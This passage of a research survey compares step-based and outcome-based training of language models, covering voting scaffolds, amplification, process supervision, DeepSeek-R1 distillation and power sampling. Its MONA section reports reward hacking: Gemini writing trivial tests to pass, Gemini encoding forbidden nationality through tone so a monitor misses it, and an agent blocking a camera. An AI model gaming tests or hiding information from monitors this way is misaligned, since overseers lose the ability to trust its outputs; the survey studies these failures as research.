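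The models mostly chose the right move but then copied the board incorrectly. On its hardest moves, o4-mini left one red checker out of a long run, while GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one. Each Tower of Hanoi disk has its own number, so a model is less likely to lose count of them. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help too, much as labelling the digits helped Gemini multiply in Raju and Netrapalli's test.

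Voting helps less when attempts repeat the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates the effective number of votes as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more attempts can never raise that number above about 3.3. Some reliability theories do not account for correlated errors. For example, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) assumes that agents may fail to answer but that any answer they certify is correct.

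Voting on finished runs doesn't solve the problem either. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that voting improved accuracy on multi-step agent tasks by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action often led to the same wrong answer across runs.

Pushkin and Abbé's repair lets the model look ahead when a move seems doubtful:

1. Ask for the next move several times in separate calls, and accept it if every reply agrees.
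2. If the replies differ, ask for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. Discard any sequence that contradicts a move already made.
4. Take the disputed move from each remaining sequence, and repeat until one answer is three votes ahead.

A model can find a hard move easier if it starts earlier. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. So isolating a call, which protects it from old mistakes, can also remove text that would have helped it.

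The table compares the share of puzzles solved with voting on isolated moves, using a required lead of three, and with lookahead.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
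| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every 255-move puzzle but solved 96% of the 288-move ones. Success depended on whether a puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong, which was hard to predict from the puzzle's length.

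The repair uses many tokens. On the 195-move puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million with lookahead and 1.5 million with voting. The repair can also miss a mistake that all the replies in the first step share. To avoid this on the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3, Pushkin and Abbé drew 70 votes per move in that step instead of 16 or 17. Removing the overlapping starts hurt performance more than removing any other part tested. Without them, o4-mini solved none of the 195-move puzzles. It solved 28% when it had them but didn't look beyond the disputed move.

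A simpler fix, filtering out invalid positions, might also have helped. The million-move system rejected any reply whose position did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé gave their voting method no such filter, and they doubt that filters can catch mistakes a model makes consistently. But the mistakes they print changed the number of checkers on the board, so a program that counted checkers would have rejected them. With that check, ordinary voting might have done better than the table suggests. Counting wouldn't catch a model that consistently misread what the online shop's owner wanted, because that mistake wouldn't change any simple count.

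Different models also failed on largely different moves. Pushkin and Abbé point out that a scaffold might therefore avoid many of the shared mistakes by sending each move to several models.

### Outcome training in these experiments

All the models in the Checkers Jumping experiments were reasoning models with outcome training. The results show that a scaffold can extend what such models do, and that outcome training had not made them reliable on every easy move. The experiments didn't test how far a model trained only by imitation could get.

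The million-move result is closer to a test of composed imitation, but it isn't a clean one, because gpt-4.1-mini may have had some outcome training. Meyerson and colleagues call it a "non-reasoning" model, but OpenAI has not published the details of how it was trained, and it came out in April 2025, after the company's first outcome-trained reasoning models.

Neither paper tried a base model. According to the voting formula, such a model would not need to be very accurate. If it got each move right 90% of the time, and a move had to lead by eight votes to be chosen, it would have a 98% chance of making a million moves without an error, using about ten valid replies per move. This assumes that errors are spread evenly across moves. A single move that the model usually gets wrong would be enough to ruin the run.

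## Experiments that train models on steps instead of results

The puzzle experiments did not change the models' weights. Unlike a scaffold, training on steps can raise the per-step success rate and teach a model when to split a problem. Researchers have trained models on steps since 2018, but few also ran outcome training on the same problems. Much of the evidence therefore shows what step training can do, but not whether outcome training would have done better.

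### Amplification on a shuffling problem

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested iterated amplification on five small algorithmic problems. In one, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to output where a given item ends up after up to 63 shuffles.

The "expert" was a short hand-written program instead of a person. It can look up where a single shuffle sends any item, and it splits longer questions in half. To find where item 5 ends up after 13 shuffles, it asks the model where item 5 is after 6. If the model answers 40, the expert asks where item 40 goes after 6 more, then looks up the last shuffle itself. Four processes run at the same time:

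1. The expert answers sample questions with the model's help, and the system records how it splits them and combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate those decisions, which saves calls to the expert.
3. This imitator answers many more questions, again with the main model's help.
4. The main model learns to give the same answers directly.

The main model starts by answering at random, but the expert doesn't need its help with questions about 2 or 3 shuffles, which lookups alone can answer. Once the model has copied those answers, the expert and model together can handle 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. The finished model answers without asking subquestions.

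Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with training the same kind of model on correct answers to the full questions. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 7,000 calls to the expert for the shuffling task and between 6,000 and 24,000 for the others.

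The result is somewhat reassuring about distillation, where each round could pass its mistakes on to the next. The model was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated, but the drop in accuracy stayed small enough for training to reach the longest questions.

A useful step doesn't have to make the problem smaller. In a task about finding the shortest route through a network, the expert compares the model's suggested next stop with an alternative and keeps whichever the model estimates to be closer to the destination. Repeating this gradually improves the model's guesses.

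However, the researchers had programmed the expert to split each problem correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real tasks. It also didn't compare amplification with reinforcement learning on outcomes. Amplification came close to training on correct answers, but only on problems with known solutions. That is a strong baseline, because correct answers are usually easier to learn from than rewards.

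### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, next tried a messier task, with people providing the examples. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained GPT-3 models to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words, although the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

A fixed program cuts a book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins about a dozen summaries at a time for the model to summarise, and this repeats until one summary covers the whole book. When summarising each piece, the model also sees as many of the earlier summaries from the same level as will fit.

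The model first learned to imitate summaries written by people. It then went through preference training, in which people compared two of its summaries of the same text. Each summary was a separate task, and no reward passed from one part of the tree to another. Raters judged even the final summary only against the summaries just below it, not against the book.

For the test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the models had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were still much worse than the ones people wrote.

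The second stage of training clearly helped the largest model. In a test on short passages, training a smaller model on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons produced better results than training it on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons also took people a third as long as writing summaries. So even for a single short step, comparisons can improve a model in ways that more imitation doesn't.

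The whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, as expected if errors accumulate. Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A fixed tree also tends to lose details that seem minor in every chapter but matter to the book, such as slowly growing resentment. Many of the final summaries read like lists of events.

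More training at the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages and the summary that joins them did about as well as one trained on the full tree.

Wu and colleagues had no model trained on whole books for comparison. Collecting examples for one would have cost over 50 times as much per book, because someone would have had to read each book. Decomposition therefore produced usable training data when training on whole books was impractical, but the experiment can't show how much it reduced quality.

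### A new context for each subproblem

In the book experiment, a program decided where to split. *Recursion of Thought* (Lee and Kim, 2023) trained models to choose the splits themselves by writing a few special markers. To add 408 and 351, for example, the model can write the subquestion 8 + 1, followed by a marker indicating that it should be solved separately. The software opens a new context containing only that subquestion, the model answers 9, and the software replaces the marker with 9. The model then writes the subquestion 40 + 35, which it splits again in another context.

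Lee and Kim trained purely by imitation. They generated correct solutions from standard procedures, such as those taught in primary school, and put the markers in the right places. They compared the result with models trained to answer immediately and models trained to write the same steps in one continuous text. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

GPT-3 was nearly perfect on all eight arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, including 48-digit addition and 16-digit multiplication. Models that answered immediately failed at these sizes, and solutions written as one continuous sequence were too long for GPT-3's context. A transformer with 536,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as the largest PaLM model, learned to multiply 32-digit numbers. Some solutions in these experiments were hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

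Continuous solutions were also nearly perfect whenever they fit in one context, at least for the small models. So the separate contexts mainly let the models work for longer, and the accuracy came from training on correct steps. A problem here can contain a thousand subproblems, so the accuracy on each has to exceed 99.9%. Lee and Kim tried several ways of prompting GPT-3, but none reached that accuracy.

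However, the models did not learn a procedure they could extend to longer problems. Training on 8-digit multiplication did not enable a model to multiply 16-digit numbers, although both use the same kinds of steps. This is a serious limitation for training on short tasks and then running long ones. Someone must also write down the correct split at every level.

### Worked solutions against final answers

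*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) directly compared the two kinds of feedback. The experiments started from one 70-billion-parameter base model and used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

One version of the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The other started with five worked examples in its prompt, generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained on those that ended in the right answer. The researchers repeated this simple form of outcome training for up to five rounds.

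They also measured reasoning errors by asking people to check solutions that reached the right answer. The table gives the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained a wrong step. Each system made 96 attempts at each test problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a scoring model, which estimates whether a solution is right.

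| Training | How it chose an answer | Wrong final answer | Wrong step, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, five examples in the prompt | Vote | 41.5% | Not measured |
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitating human solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
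| Imitating human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from a scorer trained on final answers | The same kind of scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With voting, imitation and outcome training got almost the same share of final answers right. Outcome training needed only the final answer to each problem, while imitation needed a full solution. But outcome training produced bad reasoning more often. For example, when asked how many face masks a character uses in two days if he uses six a day, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and then correctly answered 12.

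The reasoning error rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, the error rate under voting is 4.8% for imitation training and 7.9% for outcome training. If one rater is enough, the rates are 18.0% and 31.7%.

The near-tie on final answers also depends on voting. When each model gave a single answer, choosing the likeliest token at every point, the imitation-trained model got 41.1% of the problems wrong and the outcome-trained model got 36.4% wrong. Outcome training made individual attempts more reliable, but voting nearly eliminated that advantage.

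A scorer trained only on final answers also learned to judge the steps. Its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but agreed with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the scorer than computing the answer. When such a scorer provided the rewards, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels.

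They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. The problems were also only a few steps long, so the comparison can't show which kind of training would do better over hundreds of steps.

### Rewarding a step for what it should lead to

Step rewards don't necessarily stop a model from gaming the final result. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards over a whole task, so an early step can still earn credit by making a later reward easier to get. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that removes this credit.

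For an action a in a situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise

r(s, a) + the expected rewards from all later steps

and MONA tries to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens next. The model can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

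Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments, giving both the same rewards at each step. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught Gemini to write correct but trivial tests. For example, if a problem asks whether a triangle is isosceles and all ten tests use isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "True" will pass. This model's measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The setting was somewhat artificial because the prompt told Gemini it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

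In the second environment, Gemini rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances doubtfully. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

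The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent trained on the full sequence blocked the camera with one box so that it could push both in. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

Most of the reward that models lost under MONA in these tests was reward the designers didn't want them to get. The loss would be more serious where a surprising plan is also a good one. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues expect models trained with MONA to earn less reward than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition", and they don't recommend MONA for current systems.

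They did not measure this drawback on long realistic tasks, since both experiments with language models had only two steps. The grid world experiment does provide a hint of it. When they made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent did the task well only if its training also counted rewards from several steps ahead.

MONA can still do better than imitation in theory. If A is exactly the reward an expert would go on to earn after the action, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because it can choose the best next action instead of the expert's usual one. Perfect imitation would only match the expert. But the proof requires an accurate value for every action, and someone supervising the currency job would struggle to say how much Tuesday's design decision will matter on Friday.

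Calculating those values from real outcomes defeats the purpose. In the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the result to score the rewritten application. Gemini soon learned to signal nationality again. The method that Jia and colleagues analysed, which scores a step by how much it changes the chance of success, would create the same incentive. MONA also can't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answer to each test.

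### Imitating a model that learned from outcomes

The Chinese company DeepSeek considered step rewards for its reasoning models and dropped them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give three reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to tell whether a step is correct, and easy for a model to exploit the model that judges its steps.

DeepSeek's researchers rewarded final answers instead of steps. Starting from a base model, they had it attempt each problem 16 times and scored each attempt relative to the group, as (reward − average reward) / standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The score applies to the whole attempt, so nobody has to judge individual steps. This training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong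 high-school mathematicians, from 15.6% to 77.9%. A later version, DeepSeek-R1, combined imitation and reinforcement learning.

Outcome training was less useful where results were slow or hard to judge. Evaluating software takes a long time, so Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 fixed 49.2% of the bugs in one benchmark of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for the company's ordinary chat model. The researchers had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so they relied more on human examples there.

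They then tested distillation by training smaller models to imitate 800,000 examples produced with R1, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, directly on outcomes for more than 10,000 updates.

| Test | Imitating R1 | Direct outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 94.3% | 91.6% |
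| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 57.2% | 40.2% |

Imitation did better on every test, with the largest gaps on the harder mathematics and on programming. This is strong evidence that a model can learn long reasoning without receiving a reward. In a separate test on competition problems, R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens per problem, and its solutions include checking, backtracking and changes of approach. The success of imitation fits Foster and colleagues' theorem that imitating long runs need not be harder than imitating short ones, provided the learner has complete long runs to imitate.

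The content of those runs probably matters too. Human solutions show few recoveries from mistakes, like the laps that Ross and colleagues' kart driver learned from. Guo and colleagues note that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that led to the answer. R1's solutions contain mistakes followed by corrections, so a student model can learn how to recover.

But R1 wrote those solutions, and it learned to do so through outcome training. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, which has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the student. It therefore shows that a small model does better when trained to copy a large model's solutions than when trained on outcomes itself. Unlike the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, it doesn't compare imitating people with outcome training.

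Outcome training might in turn have depended on imitation. The text used to train DeepSeek's base model included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have seen some outcome-trained reasoning. To check, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so couldn't have copied a public reasoning model. Direct outcome training brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version trained to follow instructions.

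A developer can thus avoid training a model on outcomes by having it imitate another model that was trained on them, and can make as many such copies as needed. This doesn't help with problems that no available teacher can solve. Guo and colleagues think going further may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They also expect reinforcement learning to substantially improve the distilled models.

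## How much of the gain from outcome training a base model can recover

DeepSeek's base model could solve some competition problems before outcome training, and it then learned from solutions it wrote itself. Some of the ability that outcome training seems to add may therefore have been in the base model already. To find out how much, researchers try to get a base model to match its outcome-trained version without further training. They let the base model make more attempts, change how they sample its words, or give it a few of the trained model's words. Both models have the same size and imitation training, as a fair comparison requires.

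### Many attempts at each problem

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The ranking of two models on this measure can change as k grows. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Outcome training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Outcome-trained model |
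|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test problems. To estimate pass@k on a real problem, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). This is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a correct one.

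Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts and often overtook them. The next table shows how the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model changed over one training run, as measured on 821 olympiad-level problems that it hadn't trained on.

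| Training updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that outcome training makes a model choose good solutions more often but adds no new ones. Distillation did add some, since a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

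Their claim that base models win on every benchmark is a little too strong. On MATH-500, models trained with six different algorithms all had slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. Some of the base model's correct answers could also be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern also held in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

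### Choosing among the attempts

Yue and colleagues use pass@256 to find the limits of a model's ability rather than its practical value. They accept that a user would still have to recognise the correct attempt.

The usual substitute for a checker is a majority vote, which helped PaLM on word problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With 16 attempts, the base model solved 30% of the problems at least once, but its most common answer was right on only 17%. The outcome-trained version was right 19% of the time on a single attempt, slightly better than the base model's vote over 16 attempts, and 26% of the time with a vote.

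For the currency job, a test suite could select among the 256 attempts, but someone would have to pay for 256 complete runs of the job.

### Training that reaches new problems

One reason ordinary outcome training stays within the base model's range is that the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Under DeepSeek's relative scoring, if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all score zero.

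Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a training method around this gap. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the problems a model rarely or never solved. Next, they trained the model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its range, and then used outcome training on a suitable mix of difficulties. Three rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five starting models, while ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5 points.

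The result shows that training that includes rewards can extend a model's range, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher's solutions. Longer training may also extend the range without a teacher. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let their models overtake the base models at high k, so their finding is best read as describing fairly short training runs.

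### Power sampling

If outcome training mostly makes a model favour solutions that were already likely, sampling differently from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing whole replies in proportion to p^α, where p is the reply's probability under the base model and α is 4. A reply that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

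The more familiar method, low-temperature sampling, sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose a model can give one reply that opens with A, with a probability of 40%, and three that open with B, each with a probability of 20%. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent opens with A only 16% of the time, because B is the more likely first token. Power sampling opens with A 84% of the time, because the most likely complete reply opens with A.

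Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible replies, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting:

1. Write the next 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random point in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Replace the old version with the new one with probability min(1, (p(new)/p(old))^α × q(old)/q(new)), where q is the chance that rewriting from that point would produce that version.
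4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1 until the reply is finished.

The procedure usually keeps the more likely version and never checks whether an answer is correct. The table compares it with models that had outcome training on competition mathematics. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Outcome training |
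|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the gain from outcome training for both Qwen models. It also kept the base model's variety, so its pass@k didn't level off early as the trained model's did. The Phi results are weaker evidence, because outcome training barely improved that model even on mathematics. Lowering the temperature alone, which takes no extra compute, recovered between half and two-thirds of the Qwen gain.

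Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for replies that averaged 679 tokens. The total grows with the square of the reply's length, so at the same settings a 6,500-token reply would need about 85 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a variant that is up to ten times faster than the original.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, showed that these methods don't get close to the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and in practice only move towards more likely text. A much simpler procedure writes 16 replies in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of the four most likely. It scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for a power sampler and 63.1% for low temperature. When Talwar and colleagues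 trained the same base model to match the intended distribution more closely, its replies became uselessly short, because a short text is usually more likely than a long one.

All of these methods depend on correct replies being more likely than wrong ones, which is truer of some questions than others. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore adjusts the exponent for each question and reports better results than with a fixed exponent.

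### Power sampling on harder problems

MATH-500 is fairly easy for recent models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on their AIME problems, where outcome training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They limited every method to 8,192 tokens per reply.

Power sampling brought no real gain. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for always taking the base model's most likely next token. On the 90 earlier problems it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling. It also made long replies worse. The share that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more replies ended in repetition.

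Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of this model's gain, far less than Karan and Du had found with their models. The starting point explains part of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' standard sampling already used a fairly low temperature. It can't explain all of it, because Karan and Du's method still recovered 61% and 70% of the gain that remained above low-temperature sampling for the two Qwen models.

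### Borrowing the trained model's words

Zhang and colleagues then used the trained model to choose some of the tokens. At every position, both models rank the possible next tokens given the text so far. If both rank the same token first, the base model samples the next token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model's top-ranked token is used.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, or roughly 250 per reply. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from outcome training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

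A borrowed token also affects everything after it. Replies grew to about 6,200 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's, compared with 3,200 for the base model. The first borrowed token was "Alright" in all 1,920 replies, so Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of that word alone.

| Method on the 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
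| The same, with its own likeliest token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Outcome-trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

One opening word recovered 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points, or 56% of the gain. Most of this depended on using the trained model's token, since the base model's most likely token at the same positions helped much less.

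One problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 pairs. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, and in two of them it answered 118, the sum of the families. One reply that included tokens borrowed from the trained model also reached 118. The base model was about to start a new heading, but the trained model's choice, "Wait", was used instead. The reply then checked for overlap, found that (0, 0) belongs to both families, and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of that check itself, but it hadn't started one without the borrowed token.

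Writing "Wait" more often doesn't produce this benefit, because the word helps only where there is something to check. The trained model uses it almost six times per reply, but every rule that forced it into the base model's text lowered accuracy.

Borrowing also kept more variety. After 256 attempts per problem, the mixed system had solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but the lead over the base model narrowly isn't. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole reply, with odds set to match the mixed system's pass@1, reached only 61.5%. So the trained model's better choices don't have to bring the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed.

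### Why borrowing still needs outcome training

This experiment locates the gain, but it doesn't provide a way to get it from a base model alone. The trained model must already exist and must run at every position, including the 96% where the base model writes the token. Its output determines both where to intervene and what to write.

The first decision, where to intervene, may not require the trained model. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty is a very good guide to where the two models' predictions differ most. But applying power sampling only at such positions scored 9.8%, no better than the base model. The hard part is choosing the right token, which the trained model learned to do from rewards.

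People could in principle supply those choices, much as the expert in DAgger corrected the kart driver, but it would be hard in practice. In a sample of successful replies, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and a reader would struggle to tell which tokens mattered.

### Base models that have already seen the openings

Opening words like "Alright" seem to help a base model reason because of patterns in its training data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised the base model Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78% by fixing the first two tokens of its replies as a paragraph break and "Okay". The outcome-trained version scored 75%, and its training had raised the probability of that opening from 14% to 65%.

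Olmo's developers publish its training data, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. In a late stage of the base model's training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay." When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, starting responses with "Chicken" raised its score from 2% to 37%.

This weakens the case that imitating people is enough. If outcome-trained models wrote those synthetic examples, then Olmo's base model had already learned to imitate outcome-trained models, and the opening only brings that behaviour out. A model called "base" can therefore be unsuitable for a fair test, which needs a model that hasn't been trained on such text. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they note that others have reported limited gains from outcome training on Llama models too.

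### Small models and single replies

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers. The outcome training was also modest. Zhang and colleagues used a model trained for 460 updates, while DeepSeek's test of direct outcome training ran for more than 10,000.

The problems were short as well, which favours the base model when it gets many attempts. Suppose a base model gets 95% of steps right and its trained version gets 99%. On a 20-step problem, the base model succeeds 36% of the time, and a few more attempts let it catch up with the trained model. On the 300-command currency job, it would succeed about once in five million attempts, so 256 attempts would give it a 0.005% chance of succeeding at least once. The trained model would succeed 5% of the time, so it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

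Early results from agents that use tools over several turns fit this. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts and the number of turns in each. The RL-trained agent's lead grew with more attempts, while imitation training on the same data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes such gains mainly to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than to consistently better single actions. The RL-trained agent's advantage can shrink or reverse when it has only a few turns.

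## Whether composing known skills has to be trained on outcomes

If outcome training mostly improves how a model combines actions, a model might learn every skill by imitation and still need rewards to combine them. Competition problems can't settle this, because nobody knows which skills or combinations of skills a base model learned from its training text. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore taught models a few artificial skills, withheld the combinations, and compared ways of training them to combine the skills.

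Suppose a model knows two functions that change a string of letters. The function f removes adjacent repeats, so f(hello) is "helo". The function g adds the reversed string to the end, so g(helo) is "helooleh". The model could in principle work out that g(f(hello)) is "helooleh" and that f(g(hello)) is "heloleh". To do this, it has to apply the inner function first and pass the result to the outer one.

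### Training on pairs of functions

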